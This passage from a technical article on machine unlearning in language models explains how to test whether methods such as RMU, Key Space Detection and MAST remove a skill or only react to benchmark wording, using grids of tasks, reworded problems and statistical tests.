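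Holding back some of the test questions would not have exposed a classifier like this, because the sentence precedes the held-back questions too. Thaker and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. Blocking the questions it flagged gave 31.7% accuracy on WMDP biology and 54.1% on MMLU, compared with 31.2% and 57.1% for RMU. But when they trained a classifier on WMDP's forget documents instead, it did no better than guessing on the questions, because it had learned to recognise scraped articles, which look very different from multiple-choice questions.

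Combining two questions in one prompt is a better check. In one example from Thaker and colleagues, the prompt asked about a forgotten author and a retained author. A model that had never seen the forgotten author invented an answer about that author and answered the other question correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both, and ECO let both questions through. The same test would work for arithmetic. If a prompt contains Beth's problem and a question about the capital of France, a model that has lost only division will still answer "Paris".

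### Key Space Detection step by step

Key Space Detection, the method Li, Sun and Weng used to block elementary mathematics, also sorts questions, but by the model's activations. It works on the feed-forward layers, which are processing stages throughout a language model. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and the method uses the list of their activations, v.

1. Run the GSM8K training problems through the model and record v at the last token of each problem. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.)
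2. For each neuron i, calculate the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its activation over all the problems.
3. Define a box around the mean. A list v lies inside if μᵢ − ασᵢ < vᵢ < μᵢ + ασᵢ for every neuron i. The developer chooses α, which sets the size of the box.
4. When someone uses the model, check v at each step of writing the answer. If it lies inside the box, stop and return the fixed refusal.

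Li, Sun and Weng tried different box sizes on the last layer of Llama 3 8B, with GSM8K mathematics problems and MBPP programming tasks. At α = 15, or fifteen standard deviations, the box contained nearly all the mathematics problems. Between 15 and 20, it contained all of them and none of the programming tasks, and above 20 a few programming tasks began to fall inside. The box has to be this wide because a single neuron outside its range is enough to put a problem outside the box.

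The gap between 15 and 20 shows that activations can separate GSM8K from MBPP, but not which difference between the two benchmarks is responsible. A box that captured "short story with numbers in it" or "ends with a question" would produce the same gap as one that captured arithmetic.

The main results do not settle this either. Li, Sun and Weng built the box from GSM8K's training problems and tested it on GSM8K's test problems, and they used no other mathematics dataset. When they blocked mathematics and programming together in Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K, from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP, and from 51.1% to 0.5% on a second programming test, MBPP+. MBPP+ consists of MBPP problems with about 35 times as many test cases. The extra cases catch faulty programs that would otherwise pass, but they don't test whether the model can still write a program when asked in a different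 way. A model that refuses a problem also fails it regardless of the number of test cases.

The same experiment gives some evidence that the box did not capture elementary mathematics in general. MMLU includes 378 questions on elementary mathematics, or 2.7% of its 14,042 test questions. If the original model got half of them right and the box had blocked them all, the MMLU score would have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points. It fell by 0.1 points, from 64.9% to 64.8%. Unless the scoring of MMLU bypassed the box, most of those questions probably got through. They are multiple-choice and each follows five worked examples in the prompt, so they look very different from GSM8K questions.

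A direct test would only require counting how many prompts from two groups land in the box. The first group could be stories like Beth's with questions that need no arithmetic, and the second could be bare sums, invoices and equations. If the stories land inside and the second group outside, the box is tracking the style of GSM8K problems. If the reverse happens, it is tracking arithmetic, and the drop in the GSM8K score is much stronger evidence that unlearning removed the skill.

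Li, Sun and Weng also propose a gentler method, Neuron Adjust, which changes activations and lets the model answer. It compares how each neuron behaves on the forget set and on a retain set. Suppose that a neuron's input (the value just before its activation) averages μ_f with standard deviation σ_f on GSM8K, and μ_r with standard deviation σ_r on MBPP. When a new value v looks more typical of GSM8K, the method will probably replace it with

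μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) ÷ σ_f

The replacement moves a neuron's value into the range that is normal for MBPP and flips it to the other side of the average. A value is more likely to be replaced the more typical it is of GSM8K. Li, Sun and Weng adjust only the neurons whose averages differ most, which make up between 0.5% and 3% of the total in their experiments on mathematics and programming.

The choice of retain set matters even more here, since the method targets whatever distinguishes GSM8K from MBPP. It would select a neuron that responds to people's names as readily as one that responds to division. The method also treats each neuron separately, although many contribute to several skills. In a small Gemma model, Li, Sun and Weng found neurons that responded to both programming keywords and numbers. They also used Neuron Adjust to remove individual languages from a model. Removing Spanish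 or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language. Key Space Detection was more selective than Neuron Adjust.

The reported results may also be somewhat optimistic, since they are the best of three runs. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that they have no automatic way to choose α. They also acknowledge that the true region for a skill may not be box-shaped, so the box could block other, untested abilities. They add that their approach "can only remove capabilities that can be captured by a dataset".

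### Does unlearning depend on keywords?

Methods that retrain the model can also depend on surface features, and the best-known evidence is the coreset study by Pal and colleagues. A coreset is a small subset of a dataset that works about as well as the full set. The usual forget set for WMDP biology contains 600 documents, and RMU normally makes one pass through them. Pal and colleagues measure effectiveness as 100 minus the model's percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions, so guessing would score 75. Zephyr-7B started at 35.35, and RMU raised this to 69.46. When they instead ran RMU for 20 passes over a random 5% of the documents (30 in total), effectiveness averaged 72.03 across five such samples.

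The small difference in favour of the coreset is not much larger than the variation between picks, which had a standard deviation of 1.78. MMLU accuracy was slightly lower with the coreset, at 56.69% compared with 57.48% for the full set. The variety of the documents hardly mattered, at least to the WMDP score, and even six documents gave a comparable result after more than 70 passes. Twenty passes through 30 documents is the same amount of training as one pass through 600, so the result doesn't show whether less training would be enough.

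The coreset seems to have changed the model much as the full set did. When Pal and colleagues blended the parameters of the two unlearned models in different proportions, the blends were about as effective as either model. They suspect the documents are so closely related that most are redundant, and they expect a much weaker effect for a forget set of unrelated documents.

Pal and colleagues then reduced the forget set further, to keywords. They had a language model mark every word in the documents that related to chemistry, biology or disease, then deleted the rest, keeping the marked words in their original order. After 300 passes through these lists, RMU had most of the effect it had with the complete documents. The unlearned model produced nonsense when asked to continue a passage from the forget set, as did the models unlearned on full text.

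One explanation is that the model has learned to break down when certain words appear. This is plausible because RMU's forget loss pushes the activations at every token towards the same random target, so a list of technical terms could trigger the breakdown even without a sentence around them.

The keywords may instead have been enough to identify a concept. A person who reads "flour, yeast, knead, proof, oven" knows that the subject is baking, and a model may represent the subject in much the same way whether its input is the list or a recipe. In that case, unlearning the list could impair the model's performance on bread in general, including on questions that use none of the five words. Pal and colleagues' lists contained every subject word, not just a few telling ones, so they would identify the subject very well, and the experiment is consistent with both explanations.

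A researcher can separate the effect of keywords from the loss of a concept by putting the keywords in questions that don't require the concept. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced a randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19, a term that occurs often in the WMDP forget documents. They left out questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer remained and the new option was usually absurd, so a model that had only lost some specialised biology should have done at least as well as before.

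The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28% across MMLU, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with additional training to make the unlearning more robust scored below guessing in every category that Thaker and colleagues reported. A single term from the forget set was enough to stop the model from answering questions on subjects it was supposed to keep, which is strong evidence for the keyword explanation.

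The experiment shows that a keyword is sufficient to disrupt the model, but not that it is necessary. RMU may also have damaged the knowledge, in which case the model would fail even questions on the subject that avoid the usual terms. Thaker and colleagues used only one term, and they tested models unlearned in the normal way, not Pal and colleagues' coreset or keyword models. A useful further control would be to insert an equally rare word from an unrelated field, such as sailing, to check whether any odd answer option disrupts the unlearned model.

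To check whether a model that unlearned GSM8K has lost arithmetic or only reacts to the benchmark's vocabulary, a developer could use two questions. The first is a history question, such as who the first Roman emperor was, with one wrong option replaced by "Beth bakes four batches of cookies". The second is a division problem without GSM8K's usual vocabulary, such as a ratio of two voltages. A model that has lost arithmetic will answer the history question and fail the division, while a model that reacts to keywords will fail the history question and solve the division. A model that fails both may have lost the skill and acquired a trigger, or it may be damaged more generally, so the developer should also include the history question in its original form.

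### Broader forget sets

If a narrow forget set encourages a narrow change, an obvious remedy is to broaden the set. Collecting suitable text by hand is slow, so several groups have used language models to write it.

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate a textbook from only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini first divides the subject into 10 areas. For each area, it lists 20 points for each of four audiences, from primary-school pupils to doctoral students, and then writes five short chapters on every point. Zhu and colleagues keep the 20,000 longest sentences from the resulting 4,000 chapters.

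They compared the textbooks with WMDP's own expert-selected documents on two models, using three unlearning methods: RMU, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and representation rerouting (RR), which turns the activations on forget-set text away from their original direction. In the table, "general change" is the average percentage change in scores on GSM8K, MMLU and a trivia test.

| Model and method | Biology accuracy before | After, expert documents | After, textbooks | General change, expert documents | General change, textbooks |
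|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 67.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% | −5.2% | −9.4% |
| Mistral 7B, RR | 67.5% | 28.0% | 31.8% | +0.3% | −9.9% |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 67.5% | 32.3% | 34.0% | −14.5% | −22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 27.8% | 49.2% | −4.2% | +0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, RR | 71.0% | 29.2% | 37.7% | −6.2% | −4.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 71.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% | −1.3% | −6.1% |

The expert documents gave the better balance of forgetting and retention in five of the six cases. The textbooks did better in cybersecurity, where they matched or beat WMDP's documents in most cases. They were also more dependable than a simpler approach that used lists of facts about the subject written by GPT-4o-mini. With RMU on Llama 3, those lists had no effect on biology accuracy, which stayed at 71.2%.

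Zhu and colleagues credit the variety of the text, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they removed the steps that divide the subject and vary the audience, the sentences became more alike in both subjects, but the combined score for forgetting and retention fell much more in biology (from 17.83 to 14.17) than in cybersecurity (from 17.33 to 16.93). The coreset result is also evidence against a strong need for variety. However, both studies use the WMDP questions to measure forgetting, and a forget set could remove a broader range of knowledge without further lowering the score on those questions.

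The form of a forget set can greatly affect skills that unlearning isn't meant to remove. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama 3, with either excerpts from the books or a generated textbook about them as the forget set. The excerpts lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 20.6%, while the textbook lowered it only to 73.3% and removed more of the knowledge. A cybersecurity forget set scraped from the web lowered GSM8K accuracy to 1.8%, which suggests that the excerpts didn't do damage just because they and GSM8K's arithmetic problems are both stories. GSM8K accuracy may be easy to damage because the model has to write several correct steps in a row.

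The material can also come from the model itself, before unlearning. Its own answers should match what it has learned better than anyone else's text, which would reduce misalignment. Kim and colleagues ask the model about a person, break the reply into single facts, and ask follow-up questions about each. They then turn the facts into questions, ask each one several times, and discard those the model answers inconsistently. On TOFU, unlearning these questions with gradient ascent lowered the probability of correct answers about the target authors to 0.372, compared with 0.303 for the original training data. The model retained facts about other authors much better, at 0.621 compared with 0.331. However, 54% of the resulting forget set was material that the experimenters had never taught the model. Models sometimes make up the same answer consistently, which a consistency check cannot catch.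 This should be less of a problem for arithmetic, because a program can check the answers.

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a skill, Python programming, in *Reveal and Release*. They gave Llama 3 8B the task descriptions from MBPP, searched for instructions that made it produce correct and varied programs, and collected 1,009 different answers. MBPP supplied 374 reference solutions. They then trained a small add-on module to imitate the answers and subtracted it from the model's parameters, which pushes the model away from producing such programs. To protect the model's mathematical ability, they added a second module trained on GSM8K, then subtracted a third trained on the programs.

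The model's first-attempt solve rate fell from 69.3% to 0.3% on MBPP and from 56.6% to zero on MBPP+. Xie and colleagues describe this as near-complete removal of coding ability. GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.4% to 65.1%, even though GSM8K's training problems were the retain set. Some of that loss could come from removing a related skill, since many MBPP tasks are mathematical, and some could be general damage.

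The model's own answers had a clearer advantage in two other experiments, where Xie and colleagues compared the two sources at about the same level of forgetting. In one, they removed a model's ability to pick out people's names. Its average score for other kinds of names and terms was 0.280 after unlearning with its own answers and 0.228 after unlearning with an existing dataset. In the other, they removed toxic language, and using the model's own output again did less harm to its ordinary writing.

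On programming, subtracting a single module trained on external data had already lowered the MBPP score to 1.9%, so using the model's own answers could hardly lower it further. The self-generated programs were more varied than the reference solutions, but they answered the same MBPP descriptions, and the test problems also came from MBPP. To find out whether the added variety removed more of the skill, Xie and colleagues would have needed to test on programming tasks from outside MBPP.

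## Testing held-out items and related tasks

A model that has unlearned MBPP may still be able to write a working Python script for a spreadsheet, and a developer can find out only by testing it. The tests most similar to the forget set use held-out items, which are problems from the same dataset that the unlearning procedure did not use. Other datasets that need the same skill are less similar, followed by tasks that need a related skill and then unrelated tasks.

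Campbell and Fiske describe a similar scale for psychological tests. Agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait shows that the measurement is reliable, or consistent, but only agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. GSM8K's own test problems are near the reliability end of this scale.

### A grid of skills and tasks

To see how far forgetting spreads, a developer can run the same unlearning procedure on several copies of the original model, each with a different forget set, and then give every unlearned model the same tests. The results form a grid, with a row for each forget set and a column for each task. Because every score reflects both a skill and a format, the grid needs at least two skills and two formats. The relative drops in this example are invented.

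| Unlearned | Sums in stories | Bare sums | Reading questions about stories | Reading questions about notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in stories | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Bare sums | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Reading questions about stories | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Reading questions about notices | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The 0.92 in the top row is the least informative number because it comes from held-out problems of the kind that the model unlearned. Campbell and Fiske's four conditions for a table of correlations can be applied to the other cells. First, the drop on the same skill in another format (0.71) must be clearly above zero. It must also be larger than the drop on tasks that share neither the skill nor the format (0.05), and larger than the drop on tasks that share only the format (0.12). Finally, the same pattern should appear in the second row, where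 the developer unlearned arithmetic through bare sums. The third condition is the hardest to meet, and Campbell and Fiske suspected that psychological measures usually failed it. If unlearning had only made the model react badly to stories, the top row would look more like 0.92, 0.06, 0.75 and 0.04, with the 0.75 for tasks that share only the format.

Unlike a correlation table, this grid is asymmetric. Unlearning reading questions about stories lowers the score on arithmetic problems set in stories by 0.60, while unlearning those problems hardly affects reading. A model has to read a story to find the numbers in it, but it can read without doing arithmetic. When the effects in the two directions differ this much, one skill probably depends on the other.

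Researchers can also look for convergent and discriminant evidence without unlearning anything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's method to 56 benchmarks and compares how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank a set of models. Two benchmarks for the same concept should produce more similar rankings than two benchmarks for different concepts. This method takes far fewer resources than unlearning and could help a developer choose the columns of a grid. But like any leaderboard comparison, it describes only differences between models.

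Li, Sun and Weng built a grid of this kind for seven languages. Each forget set contained passages in one language, and the tests were questions about passages in all seven. They wanted large drops on the diagonal, where the model had unlearned the language of the test, and small drops elsewhere. This rule is right when each row is a different skill, because a developer who removes a model's German wants to keep its Arabic.

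This is the wrong rule when several rows of the grid stand for the same thing. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on material in English, Chinese and Russian, then had it unlearn the material in one language at a time. Both English and Chinese scores started at 97. Unlearning in English lowered the English score by 93 points and the Chinese score by only 9, which are relative drops of about 0.96 and 0.09. Although this would be close to ideal as a grid of languages, it is a failure for a developer who wanted the model to forget the material itself, because a Chinese speaker can still get nearly all of it.

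### Forgetting that stays with the training questions

Zhang and colleagues built a much larger grid in their random-label experiments. They used existing tests of common sense, reading, science, mathematics, toxic language and grammar, and several tests of entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). For each question, they took the model's answer to be whichever of the two options it gave the higher average probability per token, so it could not fail through bad formatting.

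They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 1,000 questions per task, first with the correct answers and then with an answer picked at random on every pass through the data. They used no retain set. The random-answer training continued for 100 passes, or until accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%.

The model's answers became almost random on the training questions, but the result on held-out questions depended heavily on the task. The table gives held-out accuracy for eight of the tasks, after forgetting with 100 examples and with up to 1,000.

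| Task | What it asks | 100 examples | Up to 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 66% | 50% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 84% | 76% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 77% | 50% |
| RTE | Entailment | 57% | 50% |
| CB | Entailment | 61% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 61% | 79% |
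| WNLI | Entailment, mostly about pronouns | 97% | 97% |

Unlearning failed most clearly on ARC Easy. After up to 100 passes through 1,000 science questions paired with random answers, the model still answered 86% of new questions correctly. On RTE and CB, the forgetting extended to new questions, and the model did no better than guessing. The scores of exactly 50% are partly due to the stopping rule, which ended training at about that level. The rule does not weaken the ARC Easy finding, because it gave the most training to tasks where the model was slowest to forget.

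Zhang and colleagues conclude that entailment tasks are generally easy to forget and that common-sense and science tasks are not, but some individual scores do not fit this pattern. Forgetting did not spread in MultiNLI or WNLI, though both test entailment, and it did spread in ARC Challenge, which, like ARC Easy, consists of school science questions. A developer therefore could not safely predict the result for a new dataset from the kind of skill it tests.

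In the full grid, the columns differed far more than the rows, so how much performance dropped on a task depended mostly on the task itself and not on what the model had been trained to forget. If forgetting had followed skills, the largest value in each row would have been on the diagonal. For many tasks, training on random answers to some other task's questions reduced performance more than training on random answers to their own. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions well but began to guess on entailment. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) similarly reports that unlearning in one language did not always harm that language the most.

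Without the rest of the grid, this would be easy to misread. Someone who unlearned an entailment task and saw its score fall to 50% would naturally conclude that the procedure had found its target, when the same score might have fallen after unlearning science. One way to correct for this is to subtract what the row and the column have in common with the rest of the grid:

specific drop = cell − row average − column average + grid average

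The row average reflects the general damage from one forget set, and the column average reflects how fragile a task is, whatever the model unlearns. Suppose entailment falls by 0.85 when it is the target, its row average is 0.40, its column average is 0.80, and the average of the whole grid is 0.45. The specific drop is then only 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.80 + 0.45 = 0.10. The developer should leave other rows for the same skill out of the averages, because otherwise the calculation also subtracts the spread that convergent evidence requires.

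These experiments are a limited guide to unlearning in general, because random answers are a crude method and a retain set might well have protected entailment while the model was unlearning science. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the same tasks resisted forgetting when they trained on wrong answers instead of random ones, and the broad pattern also held in GPT-J, which is slightly weaker, and GPT-2, which is about 98% smaller. Even where forgetting spread to new questions, a simple classifier could usually recover the right answers from the model's activations, so this spread does not prove that the skill is gone.

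### What predicted the spread

A task's difficulty was not consistently related to how thoroughly the model forgot it. The model forgot ARC Challenge more thoroughly than ARC Easy, even though ARC Challenge is much harder. Across all the tasks, however, accuracy after fine-tuning did not predict the forget ratio.

The number of examples was not the main explanation either, but it made some difference. Across the 19 tasks for which the paper lists results, held-out accuracy averaged 69% after forgetting with 100 examples and 65% with up to 1,000. Some individual tasks changed much more. With the larger set, BoolQ fell from 77% to 50%, while MultiNLI rose from 61% to 79%. A developer whose forgetting fails to spread to held-out items could reasonably try more examples, but should not count on that working.

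Two properties predicted to some extent how much forgetting spread. One was the model's confidence before forgetting, which Zhang and colleagues measured by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of the wrong one. Forgetting spread more in tasks where this confidence was lower. But the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues call the relationship weak in their abstract and write in their conclusion that confidence is not predictive.

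The other was the variance of the model's representations. For every question in a task, they recorded the activations at the last token, then added up how much each activation varied across questions. Forgetting spread further when this total was lower. This makes sense if a model processes similar inputs in similar ways, since an update that changes its answer to one question will tend to change its answers to the others. Entailment questions often repeat the same instruction with two new sentences, while science questions can cover a wide range of topics.

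If that is right, forgetting should spread easily from GSM8K's training problems to its test problems, because they are fairly uniform. But the variance was measured within each dataset, so low variance among GSM8K problems gives no reason to expect forgetting to spread to invoices or equations, which the model may represent quite differently. The measure is practical because it needs no correct answers. A developer could compute it before unlearning, first for the forget set alone and then for the forget set mixed with other tasks that need the same skill.

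None of these properties predicted which individual questions the model would forget. Learning order was a weak predictor, as the questions the model learned first tended to be the last it forgot.

### Selective unlearning in mathematics

The MATH experiment in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* has only one unlearning target, but it compares two unlearning methods and tests the results statistically. Before unlearning, the experimenters trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on GSM8K, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. The target was geometry, number theory, and counting and probability, and they also tested the model on the remaining MATH subjects and GSM8K.

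Full gradient ascent changes all the model's parameters. The paper's alternative is Mechanism-Aligned Selective Targeting (MAST), which changes only part of the attention layers, where a language model combines information from different positions in a text. These layers contain 112 matrices of parameters, and MAST gives each one a score:

s = ρ × log(1 + ‖Δ‖²) × (1 + |c|)

Here Δ is the change that reinforcement learning made to the matrix, and ‖Δ‖ is its size. The factor ρ is the share of the change that lies outside the matrix's main directions, and c measures how closely the change lines up with the gradient of the forget loss. MAST runs gradient ascent on the 96 matrices with the highest scores and freezes everything else. Over the whole model, ρ was 0.9998 and c was about 0.005, so the ranking probably depends mostly on how much each matrix changed.

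| Test | Before | After full gradient ascent | Relative drop | After MAST | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target MATH subjects | 45 of 150 | 22 | 0.51 | 37 | 0.18 |
| Other MATH subjects | 77 of 200 | 56 | 0.27 | 76 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | 188 of 256 | 172 | 0.09 | 190 | −0.01 |

Full gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the target far more than MAST did, but the relative drop there was only about twice that on the other MATH subjects. With MAST, nearly all of the drop was on the target, though its scores were so close to the original ones that the result could be noise.

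The paper uses McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. Questions that the model got right both times, or wrong both times, carry no information about a change, so the test ignores them. MAST left 37 of the 150 target problems right and 105 wrong, as they had been. The other eight went from right to wrong, and none went from wrong to right. If the procedure had no real tendency to lower the score, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all eight go from right to wrong is (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. An equally extreme result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this:

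p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 2/256 ≈ 0.0078

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Comparing the results problem by problem matters because the same net loss can be much weaker evidence when the model also gains some problems. If it had lost ten problems and gained two, p would have been 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹², or 0.039.

McNemar's test shows that the target score fell, but to show that it fell more than the others, the developer has to compare the drops directly. The target score fell by 5.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 9.3), and the score on other MATH subjects fell by 0.5 points (−4.0 to 5.0). The difference is 4.8 points. If the two sets of problems are independent, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly −1 to 11, which includes zero. The evidence that the target score fell more than the GSM8K score is stronger, since the interval for that difference is roughly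 2 to 10, which excludes zero.

The interval for the other MATH subjects is also wide for a net change of one problem. Its width implies that about 20 of the 200 answers changed, almost as many from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The update therefore affected those subjects, even though the total barely changed.

### What a loss of eight problems means

A low p-value is evidence that a procedure had some effect, but the effect may be small. After MAST, the model still solved 37 of the 45 target problems it had solved before (82%), which is too many to conclude that it had lost the ability to do geometry.

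MAST's stated aim is to remove reasoning that the model acquired through reinforcement learning, which is narrower than removing geometry. But the scores do not isolate that reasoning either. The base model solved 34 of the target problems before any training on GSM8K, 43 after training on worked solutions, and 45 after reinforcement learning. After MAST, it solved 37. The loss of eight is four times the net gain from reinforcement learning, but the model still solved three more problems than it did before training.

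It is also unclear whether the eight problems represent others like them. The paper describes one forget set of 150 problems and no separate held-out set, so the model may have failed on the same problems it was trained to fail. Given Zhang and colleagues' results, it is risky to assume the loss extends to new geometry problems from MATH, let alone to geometry from another source.

Other runs give a better idea of how selective the method is. With three different random seeds, the model still solved 37, 37 and 41 target problems after MAST. The run with 41 had a net loss of four, which would not be statistically significant even if no problem had gone from wrong to right (p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125). At twice the learning rate, the model solved 28 target problems, 71 from other MATH subjects and 182 from GSM8K. The relative drops are 0.38, 0.08 and 0.03, which is more convincing evidence of selectivity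 than the paper's main result. But there is little room to go further, because raising the learning rate by another half made the three scores collapse to 2, 12 and 58.

They also repeated the experiment on a second model, Qwen3-1.7B. MAST again spared GSM8K, where correct answers rose from 171 to 176. But the score on geometry, the target, fell from 41 to 32, and the score on algebra and the other retained MATH subjects fell from 74 to 57, relative drops of 22% and 23%. Full gradient ascent was worse, with relative drops of 20% and 38% at the lowest strength tested. Equal drops on target and retained subjects are not evidence that the procedure removed the target skills. They would fit the loss of something MATH problems share, which could be a mathematical skill or the way the benchmark presents its problems.

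A second row showing the results of unlearning algebra instead would help to settle this. If geometry scores held up, the two subjects would be at least partly separable in the model. If scores in both subjects fell equally whichever one was the target, "geometry" would describe the forget set but not what the model had lost.

### Skills that share parts

Unlearning a skill should sometimes lower scores outside the target, depending on how the skill is defined, though papers on unlearning usually treat any such loss as collateral damage. For example, a lower score on equations such as 3x + 7 = 25 is expected if the target was arithmetic, but is a fault if the target was only problem solving.

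Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give an example of an ability being lost because it shares part of the model with what was removed. They wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from reciting passages of its training data. In three layers, they kept the directions in the parameters that matter to many different texts and removed others that seemed to matter to only a few. The directions they kept have high curvature, meaning that the model's training loss rises steeply when the parameters move along them.

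After the edit, the model recited 3–16% as many memorised passages as before. Its accuracy was 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with the relevant text, 74–86% on factual questions without a text, and only 66–74% on mathematics. No forget set contained arithmetic, but the logic scores make general damage an unlikely explanation for the drop in mathematics.

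One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The original model found 20, 80 and 160 sheep and added them to get 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps but gave the sum as 220. It could still read the story and choose and order the operations, but it could not add the three numbers. Other answers differed more from the originals, so this example doesn't show how often only the arithmetic failed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic facts, or may need very specialised parameters to calculate precisely. If facts such as the multiplication table are memorised text, losing them is arguably part of what the edit was supposed to do.

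When a developer knows which part two tasks share, they can estimate how far damage to that part should lower the score on the related task. Suppose again that unlearning lowers accuracy on single calculations from 98% to 60%, and that each problem in an algebra set needs two calculations. If nothing else has changed and errors are independent, the algebra score should fall to (0.60 ÷ 0.98)², or 37%, of its earlier value, so a model that scored 80% would now score 30%. A fall to 10% would mean the procedure had damaged something else as well. Giving the model a calculator is a more direct check, because any loss that comes only from calculation should then disappear.

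Unlearning can remove some skills while largely preserving others that look closely related. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and the four operations of arithmetic, written both as equations and as short word problems. They then tried to make it unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Their most successful method trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens whenever it saw a multiplication or division question. Accuracy on those questions fell from 86.75% to 1.25% (a relative drop of 0.99), while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 87.5% to 79.5% (a relative drop of 0.09).

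Forgetting in this experiment also spread to calculations outside the unlearning data. The procedure took ten steps with 40 questions each, so it used at most 400 different calculations. Whole numbers from 1 to 20 allow 400 multiplications and 400 divisions, so at least half of the possible calculations were missing from the unlearning data. The model still failed nearly every test question. It may have lost the two operations, or it may have learned to fail on questions with a multiplication or division sign or the wording of the matching story templates. The test questions came from the same generator as the unlearning questions, so the results fit either explanation.

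Removing one skill while keeping another can also be easier than doing the reverse. Li, Sun and Weng tested Selective Pruning, an older method that deletes neurons according to how much they matter to the forget set compared with the retain set. It removed mathematics and left programming largely intact. When they used it to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense, even when they deleted only 0.01% of the neurons. They suspect that the two skills share neurons. That could be true, but the model lost much more than programming and mathematics, so everything it does probably relied on some of the deleted neurons.

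How much two skills share also depends on the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six small models on the same English Wikipedia articles. They let biology articles change only a small, reserved set of parameters for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training, depending on the model. The longer this restriction lasted, the more distinct the model's representations of biology were from those of other subjects.

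They then unlearned biology in all six models with three methods, and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, one of them RMU, the damage was about four times smaller in the models that kept biology most separate than in the ordinary model. With the third it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the difference was within the margin of error. The special training may have changed the models in other ways, but the forget set, the retain set and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. The results in a grid therefore depend on the model as well as the method, and a developer cannot assume that a good result on one model will hold for another.

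Wybitul and colleagues also tested medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology but were not in the retain set. The model lost more ability in these subjects than in the retained ones. Some of this loss is expected under the definition, since an article on medicine contains a good deal of biology. To find out how much, a developer would have to test the parts of medicine that need no biology, such as the history of hospitals, separately from those that do.

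A model can also keep scoring well after it loses a skill if it can use a related one instead. A model that can no longer divide but can still multiply may work out 96 ÷ 16 by trying 16 × 5 and then 16 × 6. If it can write out its working, it will pass a division test by this slower route. A developer who wants it to fail has to remove multiplication as well, or define the target as division in a single step and not let the model write out any working in the test.

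## Rewording the problems and changing their format

Two tasks in a grid, such as word problems and bare sums, usually differ in several ways, including length, vocabulary and the size of the numbers. A developer can find out which of these features the forgetting depends on by changing one feature of a problem at a time.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* defines the scope of an unlearning request as every text that expresses the same knowledge, for the purposes of the task, as an item in the forget set. The scope of Beth's problem therefore includes 96 ÷ 16 if the target is arithmetic, but not if the target is problem solving.

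### One problem in nine versions

The last column of the table refers to the five parts of solving a word problem: reading the story, choosing the operations, calculating, chaining the steps and formatting the answer.

| Version | Text | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? | All five parts |
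| New names and numbers | Omar bakes five batches of rolls, three dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 20 people. How many does each person get? | All five parts |
| Paraphrase | Sixteen people split Beth's cookies evenly. She made four batches of two dozen. What is one person's share? | All five parts |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, with "The oven takes 10 minutes to heat up" in the middle | All five parts, and leaving out the 10 |
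| Bare expression | (4 × 2 × 12) ÷ 16 = ? | Calculating, chaining, formatting |
| Multiple choice | The original, with the options A. 4, B. 6, C. 8, D. 12 | Reading, choosing, calculating, chaining, and picking a letter |
| Writing code | Write a Python function that works out each person's share from the number of batches, dozens and people. | Reading, choosing, and knowing Python |
| Reading code | What does print(4 * 2 * 12 // 16) display? | Calculating, chaining, and knowing Python |
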